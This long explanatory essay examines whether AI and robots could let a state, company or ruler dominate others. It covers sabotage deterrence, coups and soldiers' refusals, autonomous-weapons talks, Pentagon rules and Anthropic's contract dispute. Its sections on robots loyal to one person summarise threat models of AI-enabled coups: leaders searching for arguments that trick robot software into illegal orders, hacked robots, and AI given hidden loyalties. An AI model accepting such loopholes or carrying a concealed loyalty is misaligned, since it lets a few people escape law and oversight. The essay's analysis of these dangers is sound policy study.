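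But that example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, while Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold one, which would make the missile and the interceptor cost the same and so favour the richer side. Even a tenfold fall is a lot, because research and office work take up only about half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies whose accounts he uses. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall about two- or threefold. The rest would have to come from production and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, since a satellite instrument that sells for over $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

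The defender can also react. Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani accept that AI may help an attacker find its targets, but according to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, they expect physics and countermeasures to limit this help. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that the defender may not react in time, because states take a very long time to modify the systems their nuclear defence depends on.

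If Pimpale is right, robot soldiers would matter less to a decisive advantage than satellites and interceptors. Hendrycks and colleagues also give more space to weapons such as cyber attacks, electromagnetic pulses that burn out electronics, and advanced drones. Software is quicker to produce than an army, and a leader that had disabled its rivals' defences could get much of what it wanted by threats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the opposite view, that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones. If so, the factories would matter most. On either view, occupying territory would still be difficult, because interceptors cannot search houses or guard markets.

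Nuclear deterrence also protects few countries directly, since only nine have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly, which would overcome even those weapons, from "subnuclear dominance", an overwhelming advantage in everything short of nuclear war. A state with subnuclear dominance could not give orders to Russia or China, but it might be able to give orders to most countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them. Subnuclear dominance would require far less AI progress than world domination.

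### Would rivals wait?

A state that expected to fall behind for good might act before its rival was ready, as Germany's leaders did in 1914. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, propose turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce a strategic monopoly. A power would start with spying and covert sabotage and, if those failed, escalate to cyber attacks and then to physical attacks on data centres.

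This plan relies on stopping the project before it succeeds, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on a promise to strike back. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that rivals could stop the project because the data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, security at most AI companies is poor, and only a few suppliers make the best chips.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still help, because the leader would have to spend money on protection and would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, above all AI research done by AI with no people involved. David Abecassis objects that such research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before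 rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years.

They also argue that vague limits can deter rivals, citing the American power grid. No rival has brought it down by cyber attack, even though the United States has never said exactly what would trigger retaliation. The comparison is weaker than it looks because everyone notices a blackout, while rivals may not be able to tell from outside what the AI in a data centre is working on.

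An industrial explosion would be easier to see, because satellites would show the new factories and power stations for years. But it would be harder to stop by sabotage, because thousands of factories would be making cars, houses and robots at the same time, and none would be the obvious target. Pimpale adds that attacks on data centres only help before the leader has trained AI that is good enough.

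Attempts to stop the leader could also cause the war they are meant to prevent, so the race could put countries in great danger even if nobody wins it. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that governments might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid losing their sovereignty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer an outright attack if it lost hope of stealing or disrupting its rivals' models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a weaker nuclear power might also let machines decide when to launch, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

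Rivals may also catch up. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics of the deterrence plan, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, but not one whose AI was only slightly worse. Supporters of the argument reply that a lead of months could be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a rapid burst of AI progress could turn that lead into the gap between human-level and far superhuman systems.

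Both sides could be right about different stages. A lead of a few months could matter a lot in software, where a year's progress might take only weeks. It matters much less in building factories, which takes years, unless the AI lead lasts that long. A rival that stole or copied the software six months later could start its own factories before the leader had finished many. To gain lasting power from robots, a country would have to keep the software secret while using it in millions of machines, some of which its enemies would capture.

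### Would the leader be a state or a company?

A state that led in AI would already have an army, the legal power to take over factories, and in some cases nuclear weapons, while a company might have little besides the AI. 80,000 Hours warns that a single company could end up with 10 or 100 times the intellectual capacity of today's whole scientific community, while the rest of the world looked much as it does now.

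The company would then have to turn its ideas into power without losing control of them. In *Superintelligence 7*, a 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's argument led by Katja Grace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought that a firm with great economic power was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to take the world's resources. He made an exception for sudden change. If AI research quickly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent before anyone reacted.

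The participants also discussed the atomic bomb, which only the United States had between 1945 and 1949. One suggested that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted this, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the bomb project would have struggled to do so.

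A company with robot factories would be in a similar position to that small group. Its factories would stand on a state's territory, depend on that state's roads, power lines and permits, and be much harder to hide than software. Governments have also shown that they will intervene. In 2026, as Binder notes, the American government temporarily placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. A company could escape this kind of control more easily if the government could no longer run its army or its factories without the company's AI.

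## Could robots free a ruler from depending on soldiers?

A government can seize a company's factories only if police or soldiers carry out the order. Dictators need them as much as elected leaders do, and soldiers who refused to act have brought down some strong governments. A ruler with enough obedient robots might not need soldiers.

### Why a dictator needs the army

Police and secret services do most of the everyday repression in a dictatorship, but they don't have the people, equipment or training to stop tens of thousands of protesters. The army is therefore the dictator's last resort, as the political scientist Milan Svolik explains in *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (2012). But an army strong enough to defeat a crowd could also take power itself.

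Tunisia's presidents reduced this danger by keeping the army small, badly equipped and out of politics, so the army had little to lose if the government fell. Svolik writes that when protests overwhelmed the police in January 2011, General Rachid Ammar, the army's chief of staff, defied an order to help the police, and President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali fled the country.

Cuban governments in the 1930s relied so heavily on the army to control unrest that they could not refuse its demands. In 1936 President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army chief, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress did so because it expected a coup if it refused.

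Many rulers buy the army's support. The Egyptian and Syrian armies ran their own businesses, which Svolik compares to the payments Roman emperors made to their guards. He quotes the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1741 that a tyrant could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler would not have to persuade robots or buy their support.

Rulers have also looked for troops who are less likely to refuse orders. Saddam Hussein filled Iraq's security services with people from his home region of Tikrit. In Syria, the Assad family gave key posts to fellow Alawis, a religious minority with reason to fear falling with the government. Bahrain's monarchy survived the protests of 2011 with the help of 1,200 soldiers from Saudi Arabia. Robots would be even less likely to refuse, because they have no family ties to protesters.

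### How officers decide whether to obey

An officer who is thinking of disobeying has to guess what other officers will do. The political scientist Naunihal Singh describes coups as coordination games, in which people mainly want to make the same choice as everyone else. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), he says that officers fear ending up on the losing side. They also fear that a divided army will lead to civil war, as happened in Spain in the 1930s. An officer may join the side he likes less because he thinks it is winning.

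Small differences in commanders' willingness to disobey can have large effects. Suppose ten commanders receive an order to fire on a crowd. The first will refuse whatever happens, the second will refuse if one other commander has, the third if two others have, and so on. All ten refuse. But if the second commander, like the third, waits for two others, only the first refuses, and the ruler can replace him.

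Singh's book *Seizing Power* draws on a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and on interviews with officers in Ghana. Most of the officers told him their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) thinks Singh underrates beliefs, partly because seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. When young officers occupied central Tokyo in 1936, for example, some generals seemed ready to support them until the emperor, whom the Japanese considered divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

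The Japanese case fits Singh's theory better than Orbach acknowledges. Because everyone revered the emperor, his order also let each officer predict what the others would do.

### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

In October 1989 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, ordered officials to prevent any further demonstrations. The authorities in Leipzig assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers, secret-police troops and factory militiamen for October 9. They planned to split up any march and arrest its leaders, according to the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle's *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. Police commanders expected up to 50,000 people, but more than 70,000 came.

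Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the security forces' will to act. At 6:35 p.m. the regional police chief got the interior minister's permission to protect his own men instead of attacking. A party official had phoned Berlin to ask whether to break up the march at the main station, but the marchers had passed it by the time Berlin called back. Five militia companies already had only 40 to 58 percent of their men, because the rest had stayed home or changed sides.

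Leipzig was not a clear case of mutiny, though. *9 October in Leipzig* emphasises that no order to intervene came from Berlin, so nobody found out whether the men who turned up would have fired. Robots would all have turned up, but their commanders would still have faced a crowd too big to push aside, and would have had to choose between letting it pass and killing people.

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. A deputy defence minister ordered Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne forces, to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Grachev later said that he and all his deputies refused. According to The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011), Grachev mainly wanted to end up on the winning side.

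The plotters also wanted Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, to storm the Russian parliament. Yeltsin said that senior officers threatened about 20 of its commanders, one by one, with court martial and execution, and that all refused. The Los Angeles Times article *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men Who Had the Guts to Say No* reports his claim that the plotters postponed the attack four times, from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m. The attack never happened, and the coup collapsed.

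The praise suited both Yeltsin and the men he praised. After the coup failed, many officers played down their part in it. Grachev testified that he had attended two planning sessions for the coup, according to a history on the website of RESDAL, a Latin American defence research network. Singh's explanation, as Orbach summarises it, depends less on individual courage. The plotters had far more force than Yeltsin, but Yeltsin's side spread stories that soldiers were deserting in large numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey and cancelled the attack. Such stories would not have worried them if they had commanded robots that always obeyed.

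In May 1989, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping decided to impose martial law on Beijing, which was full of protesters. On May 18, General Xu Qinxian received orders to send 15,000 soldiers of his 38th Group Army into the city, with 200 to 300 armoured vehicles. A recording of his court martial appeared online in late 2025, and Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a transcript. Xu said he had argued that a mass political movement needed a political solution, and had warned that there were good and bad people in the crowd and that whoever carried out the order might become "a sinner of history". He was unwilling to take part, but he still passed the order to his army by telephone.

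According to Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026), Xu's fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead them after all. They did not know that his superiors had decided the night before to remove him. His army went in without him. On May 20 the people of Beijing blocked it, but two weeks later the army shot its way into the centre and killed at least hundreds of people.

Others shared Xu's doubts. Seven retired generals asked in a letter for a peaceful solution, and the head of the Communist Party refused to enforce martial law. Torigian thinks that such people held back because rejecting Deng would have meant rejecting the party, to which they had devoted their lives. In the example of the ten commanders, Xu corresponds to the first, and the second was still waiting for someone else to act.

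### What happens when security forces change sides

Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared major violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers from 1900 to 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for the violent ones. Part of the explanation is that soldiers are more willing to defect to people who aren't trying to kill them. Shooting unarmed people can also turn officials, the public and foreign governments against the regime.

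The two researchers later expanded the study into a book on 323 campaigns. David Cortright reports in his *Review* of the book for E-International Relations that defections by security forces raise a campaign's chance of success by 60 percent. According to Levine, in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, 60 percent of the larger nonviolent campaigns achieved such defections.

These figures probably overstate how much defections cause success. If Singh is right, many soldiers change sides because they see the campaign is about to win. Even so, a ruler whose soldiers could not defect would be able to fight on after most human armies would have given up.

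Protesters would still have other ways to put pressure on a ruler with a robot army. They could persuade civil servants to stop working, win over foreign governments, or go on strike, though a strike is only powerful while the ruler needs the strikers. Governments used violence against 88 percent of the campaigns in the study, and many of those campaigns succeeded anyway.

### Robots loyal to one person

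Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a ruler replace soldiers, officials and workers who go on strike. The machines would have a "singular loyalty", meaning they would put obedience to one person or a small group ahead of the law and the country's institutions.

The military scenario in *AI-enabled coups* begins with rising tension between two powers. Officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders, and the army is rushing to keep up with its rival. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody clearly settles which comes first if they conflict. As a result, the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders, including ones that help the head of state seize power.

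Robots could free a ruler from depending on soldiers even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought them. The head of state has a legitimate claim to command the army, and it is hard to write a good rule for whom a robot should obey when authorities conflict. If the president and the courts disagree about what the law requires, for example, the robot needs some way to choose between them. It may also have less information than a soldier about recent events, so people could deceive it more easily. A robot that follows the letter of the law might accept a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

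The head of state could also look for such loopholes in advance. A general who sounds out a colonel about a coup risks arrest, but Forethought's researchers suggest that a leader with enough computing power could search for arguments that the robots' software would accept. If all the robots ran the same software, an argument that worked on one would probably work on all of them, so the leader would face little of the uncertainty that stopped the plotters in Moscow.

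Robots could make a coup possible without replacing the whole army. In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon and 60 overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin. In 1981, ten soldiers were enough to overthrew the government of Ghana. But these coups worked because the rest of the army stayed out of them. Soldiers in established democracies expect each other to defend the constitution, so a few hundred robots around a parliament might soon have to fight human troops. Forethought also considers plotters who hack the army's robots or secretly build their own, and warns that developers could give AI systems a hidden loyalty to one person.

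All this assumes technology that does not exist yet. Forethought's researchers are considering AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power, including persuasion and running a government, and robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. In April 2025 they called the necessary capabilities "far beyond" those of the time. AI has since advanced quickly in programming and mathematics, but the ground robots in Ukraine still can't clear a building or repair each other.

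### How many people would still have to agree?

Today's robots depend on operators, mechanics, parts suppliers and the people who run the radio or satellite network. Any of them could refuse to help a ruler, and some may live abroad.

Suppose a ruler wants 10,000 robots on duty in the capital day and night. Operators work eight-hour shifts, and every ten robots need one support worker, such as a mechanic or network engineer, though that ratio is only a guess.

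| Robots per operator | Operators on duty | Operators for three shifts | Support workers | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,300 |

With one robot per operator, the ruler needs slightly more people than the 30,000 soldiers it would take to cover the same posts in three shifts. With a hundred robots per operator, the number of operators falls to a hundredth, but the total falls only to about a twenty-fourth because the number of support workers stays the same. Support workers then outnumber operators by more than three to one.

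Armies are far from having one operator control a hundred robots in combat. A Ukrainian operator usually drives only one moving robot at a time. Using robots to control a crowd would be especially demanding, because dozens of them might each face a different situation at once. One operator could manage a hundred robots there only by letting the software decide when to use force.

The effect of a refusal also depends on who refuses. If an operator stops work, the robots that person controls stop at once, unless a commander can transfer them to someone else. A mechanics' strike might take days or weeks to have an effect, so it might be too late to stop a coup like the one in Moscow, which lasted three days. It would have a better chance against a ruler who tried to govern with robots for years.

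A smaller group is easier to select and watch. Saddam Hussein could not have staffed his whole army from Tikrit, but a ruler who needed only 1,300 people could choose relatives and old friends. A plot would also be easier to keep secret. If everyone in the group had to know about it beforehand, and each person independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away, 31,000 people would almost certainly expose it. With 4,000 people it would stay secret about 2 percent of the time, and with 1,300 about 27 percent.

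But each member of a small group is harder to replace and so can demand more. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models how specialised security agents use their position to gain political influence or enrich themselves at the ruler's expense. An engineer who controlled the software of 10,000 robots could make demands, as Batista did in Cuba, or take power directly. The ruler would depend on the engineer until machines could do that job too, which Forethought expects to happen eventually.

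Engineers could also build robots to refuse unlawful orders, one of the safeguards Forethought proposes. Current military AI follows instructions and leaves the operator to judge whether they are legal. Commanders may not want a weapon that makes this judgement itself, because it might refuse a lawful order in battle, or an enemy might trick it into refusing.

If it worked, such a robot could be a stronger check than a human officer. Xu's soldiers went into Beijing without him, but 10,000 robots with the same software would probably all refuse. The ruler might then try to replace the software as quickly as Xu's superiors replaced him, so the protection would depend on who could change the software.

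### Robots in police work and at borders

Governments already use robots against people on their own territory. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and took cover in a college building. After hours of failed negotiations, the police put an explosive charge on a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and blew him up. This was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The robot protected the officers from danger, but they could still have refused to use it, because they made the decision and steered the machine.

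American police have received hundreds of robots, mostly for bomb disposal, through a Pentagon programme that gives away surplus military equipment. Some departments, including those in Topeka and Los Angeles, also have robot dogs. In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it was testing Ghost Robotics' robot dogs for patrols on the Mexican border. Singapore used a Spot robot in 2020 to remind people in a park to keep their distance during the pandemic. In late 2025 the Chinese company UBTech announced a contract to put humanoid robots at crossings on China's border with Vietnam, for jobs such as guiding travellers.

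These machines mostly watch, inspect or give information. Israel has come closer to using robots against crowds. In 2022 it installed remotely controlled guns in the occupied West Bank, in Hebron and at a Palestinian refugee camp. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Software helps track targets, but a soldier decides whether to fire.

Remote control could make refusals less common long before robots can act by themselves. Levine notes that many successful campaigns have involved fraternisation, in which protesters talk to and befriend the soldiers in front of them. They can't do this with an operator in another building. But an operator who is in no danger has less reason to shoot in panic, so distance could also prevent some killings.

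### Drones in the hands of rebels

Cheap flying drones have strengthened rulers' armed opponents too. The number of non-state groups launching drone attacks rose from six in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40, according to *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025). A commercial drone costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, compared with several million for a military helicopter. In Myanmar, an engineer for a rebel group can build drones in a cave with a 3-D printer and parts from Chinese commercial models.

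Schwartz and colleagues argue that drones make civil wars easier to start because rebels can afford them, and easier for foreign governments to join because they don't have to risk their own soldiers. Rwandan drone strikes, for example, helped the M23 rebels capture Goma, the largest city in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Drones may also make wars longer, since it is hard for an army to advance when the enemy can see it coming. In Sudan, only the government's forces had air power until the United Arab Emirates supplied the other side with Chinese drones.

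Governments also gain from drones. China has used them to monitor Uyghurs in Xinjiang. In Ethiopia, cheap drones may have made the government less willing to negotiate, and arguably caused thousands more civilian casualties. A growing number of armed groups have drones, but that doesn't show that rebels usually win.

A ruler with a robot army might therefore face a long civil war rather than submission. But rebel drones would be a poor replacement for soldiers who refuse to fire. The people of Leipzig had to be brave enough to join a march, whereas an armed group has to find weapons, hide from the government and often secure a foreign sponsor. In Stephan and Chenoweth's data, violent campaigns succeeded half as often as nonviolent ones.

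## What rules and refusals restrain armies and robot makers?

Armed rebels are a poor defence against a ruler who already has obedient robots, so it matters whether anyone can limit such forces before a ruler has them. Diplomats, defence ministries and companies have all tried, but few of their rules address who commands a machine, since most concern how it chooses its targets.

### The Geneva talks

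The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. It bans or regulates weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. The members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

On November 21, 2026, after a week of meetings in Geneva, the members gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the members won't decide whether the instrument will be a binding treaty or a set of guidelines until the drafting ends.

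Most governments that took a position wanted more regulation. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes a slower plan from the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, with 15 days of negotiations in each of two years. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one.

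The proposal lost most of its force on the last night. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2 a.m. the text still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so it has a reason to stress the defeat. But *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL, also describes a softened agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord. The Swiss diplomats who ran the conference called the result a significant step forward, because for more than ten years the members had only discussed the subject.

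The United States prefers something closer to guidelines than a treaty, and argues that the laws of war already govern these weapons. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that Russia, India and Turkey support this position, and that American diplomats formally asked at least six governments to back it. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting in September at which the Russian delegate saw no convincing case for restricting the weapons in advance. He thought they could reduce the harm of war, and wanted each state to decide how people should control them.

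No government in Geneva disputes that the laws of war apply. Those laws require an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but they don't specify how much of that judgement a person has to make. Austria's delegate warned that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way. The American and Russian position leaves countries free to do so, which suits the United States and Russia because both are developing the weapons.

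### What a treaty would and would not forbid

The experts had already agreed on parts of a possible text. Their December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has told it what kind of target to look for.

The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also prohibits attacks on civilians. Those acts are largely illegal with any weapon. The newer ideas are measures that states "should" take, such as limiting where a weapon operates, how long it runs and how many attacks it makes by itself. States should also make sure people can switch it off in time and that it can't significantly change its own mission.

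The experts adopted a later version by consensus on September 4, 2026, though Austria complained that a few delegations had forced out important paragraphs at the last minute. The chair also had to explain the limits of the definition. In the United Nations transcript, he distinguishes between officers picking out a particular enemy formation themselves and officers giving the machine a category of targets to choose from. A system that chooses within a category counts as autonomous. By that test, the Ukrainian grenade turret that can cover a wooded area would be an autonomous weapon if it chose its own targets among any infantry it found there, but probably not if it only spread grenades over soldiers whom a drone crew had already picked out.

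Remotely controlled robots fall outside the definition. A state could invade its neighbour with 100,000 of them, each with an operator who chose the targets, and break none of these rules as long as the operators obeyed the ordinary laws of war. The invasion would still be illegal, because the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other's territory. The Security Council is supposed to enforce that rule, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States, Russia and China, can veto its decisions. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution against its own invasion of Ukraine.

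A strict treaty could still make domination harder by preserving the jobs of people who might refuse an order. If a person had to examine and approve every attack, one operator could not manage a hundred robots in a fight, so an occupier would need many operators. The draft calls only for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which a commander might satisfy by setting limits for a whole fleet before it leaves.

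The convention also does little to stop a government from dominating its own people. It covers wars between states and, for members that accepted a 2001 amendment, civil wars, but it does not cover riots and other internal disturbances. A ruler who sent autonomous robots against protesters might violate human rights law and the country's constitution without violating a new weapons treaty.

Enforcement would mostly fall to the states that own the weapons. The draft directs them to investigate incidents and punish violations by their own people, but it creates no inspectors. Inspection would be difficult anyway, because the difference between a gun that needs permission to fire and one that doesn't may be a few lines of software.

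Governments that want a stronger treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines did this in 1997. Their treaty has more than 150 members, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. South Africa, South Korea and India argued in September against moving the talks elsewhere because the convention includes the major military powers. A separate treaty could stop many smaller countries from buying autonomous weapons and stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind the states most able to dominate others with them.

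### What the Pentagon and China require of themselves

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It binds the American armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a commander may exercise that judgment when deciding to switch the weapon on. The directive does not ban machines that kill without human approval, although people often describe it as doing so.

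The directive works mainly through two reviews. Before an autonomous weapon enters formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before troops receive it, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary responsible for buying weapons must approve it. The developers have to show through realistic tests that the weapon works as intended against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator.

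Some weapons don't need the senior review. A gun such as the Phalanx, which defends a crewed ship or base against sudden attack, is exempt if an operator supervises it. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

All the reviewers work for the same department and, ultimately, for the president. The directive may stop a careless programme, or one that would embarrass the military, but it can't do much about a president who wants robots that obey only the president. It doesn't limit which countries the United States invades or how many robots it builds. A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, though a 2023 law requires the department to tell Congress about changes.

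The Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons were under pressure in 2026. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, links this to the department's push to put AI into weapons without agreement on what an autonomous weapon is, and recommends updating the definitions rather than starting over. The definitions determine which weapons need senior approval, so a small change of wording could exempt a whole class of robots from review.

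China's public position sounds stricter. In 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would hardly have covered anything. To qualify, a weapon had to act without people throughout its mission, be impossible to stop once it had started, kill indiscriminately, and learn by itself in ways that exceeded its users' expectations. In September 2026 China's delegate in Geneva supported further rules under the convention and asked for a mandate that every member could accept. Outsiders know much less about the Chinese army's internal rules, so they can't tell whether China's diplomatic position affects what its engineers build.

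### The robot makers' promise

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other companies promised in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots or the software that makes the robots move, and not to help others do so. They also promised to check customers' plans for signs of weapons "when possible". They said they did not object to the existing technologies governments used to defend themselves.

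The letter binds only the six companies, and no court or agency enforces it. A company that broke the promise would lose some of its reputation and perhaps some customers. Ghost Robotics, which had displayed a robot dog with a rifle at an American army trade show in 2021, did not sign.

The risk was already obvious in August 2022, when a Russian firm showed a robot dog with a grenade launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. Under its black cloth, the machine appeared to be an ordinary Unitree robot. Unitree may have kept its promise, but armed Unitree robots still appeared after the letter, in a test by the American Marines and on Chinese state television.

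Companies could make such promises harder to get around. A robot's software could refuse to run with an unfamiliar load on its back, or the maker could cut off updates to a machine seen with a gun. But these controls would also let the maker disable other people's robots remotely, a power that already worries the American government and buyers of Turkish drones.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A more serious refusal came from Anthropic, the software company that develops the Claude AI models. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million and supplied Claude for use on classified networks. Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and he later gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

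Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. He thought autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for national defence, but argued that current AI was too unreliable to control them and would put soldiers and civilians in danger. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can legally buy scattered records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

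Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that the department had its own policy on autonomous weapons. They objected mainly on principle, arguing that elected leaders, unlike a company, answer to voters for military decisions, and that officers can't stop mid-operation to ask a supplier whether its terms allow the next step.

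About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label the government had previously used for suppliers with links to foreign adversaries. The same evening, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

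Anthropic sued in two courts. In March 2026 a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation, made under another law, while it considered the case. Neither court had by then decided whether a supplier may set limits on how an army uses its AI.

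Anthropic's refusal bound no one but its customer, and the company could enforce it only by withholding its product. But it meant that someone outside the chain of command could refuse to take part, as a conscript or a mechanic might. Anthropic also had to explain itself publicly, so voters learned about a disagreement that might otherwise have stayed inside the Pentagon.

A supplier's refusal matters more when there are fewer suppliers. If several companies sell equally good AI, the army can replace the one that refuses within months, so the refusal mostly causes delay. If only one company has AI that good, its refusal can stop a government, but then a few executives have a veto over a country's army. They could use it to oppose a war of conquest, but also to get a law they wanted.

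A company can also abandon the limits it sets. After protests by its employees, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but it withdrew the promise in February 2025. If the limits are worth having, a legislature can make them binding on every supplier and on the army. The argument for a company's veto is strongest while no such law exists.

### AI that puts the law above its commander

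*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when the person giving them orders insists. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their employer and break the law when that serves the employer's interests. Until now the law has controlled organisations partly by threatening the people who work in them, but an AI agent doesn't fear prison. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore give AI systems legal duties without legal rights, starting where lawless agents could do the most harm, above all in government.

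Robots built to follow the law would address the danger that robots will replace people who might have refused an order. They would not help a president close down parliament, but they would still follow bad laws. The German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws in March 1933, and much of what his officials did afterwards was formally legal. Law-following robots would also do little to protect people abroad, because a state can authorise an invasion under its own law. They would protect foreigners only if their designers put international law above national law, and few governments would buy such robots.

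Somebody also has to decide which software the robots run. A law could require three separate authorities, such as the defence ministry, a court and a legislative committee, to sign any change to the rules about whom the robots obey, so that no single office could give itself a private army by changing the software.

Forethought's work on coups also recommends sharing control of powerful AI among several groups. Suppose a country divides its robots among five commands, and a plotter needs three of them to take power. If the plotter has an independent 20 percent chance of gaining control of each command, the chance of getting at least three is about 6 percent. If all five run the same software with the same flaw, one success gives the plotter all of them, and the chance rises to 20 percent. Separate commanders therefore offer little protection unless the commands also have different suppliers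 and different people in charge of updates.

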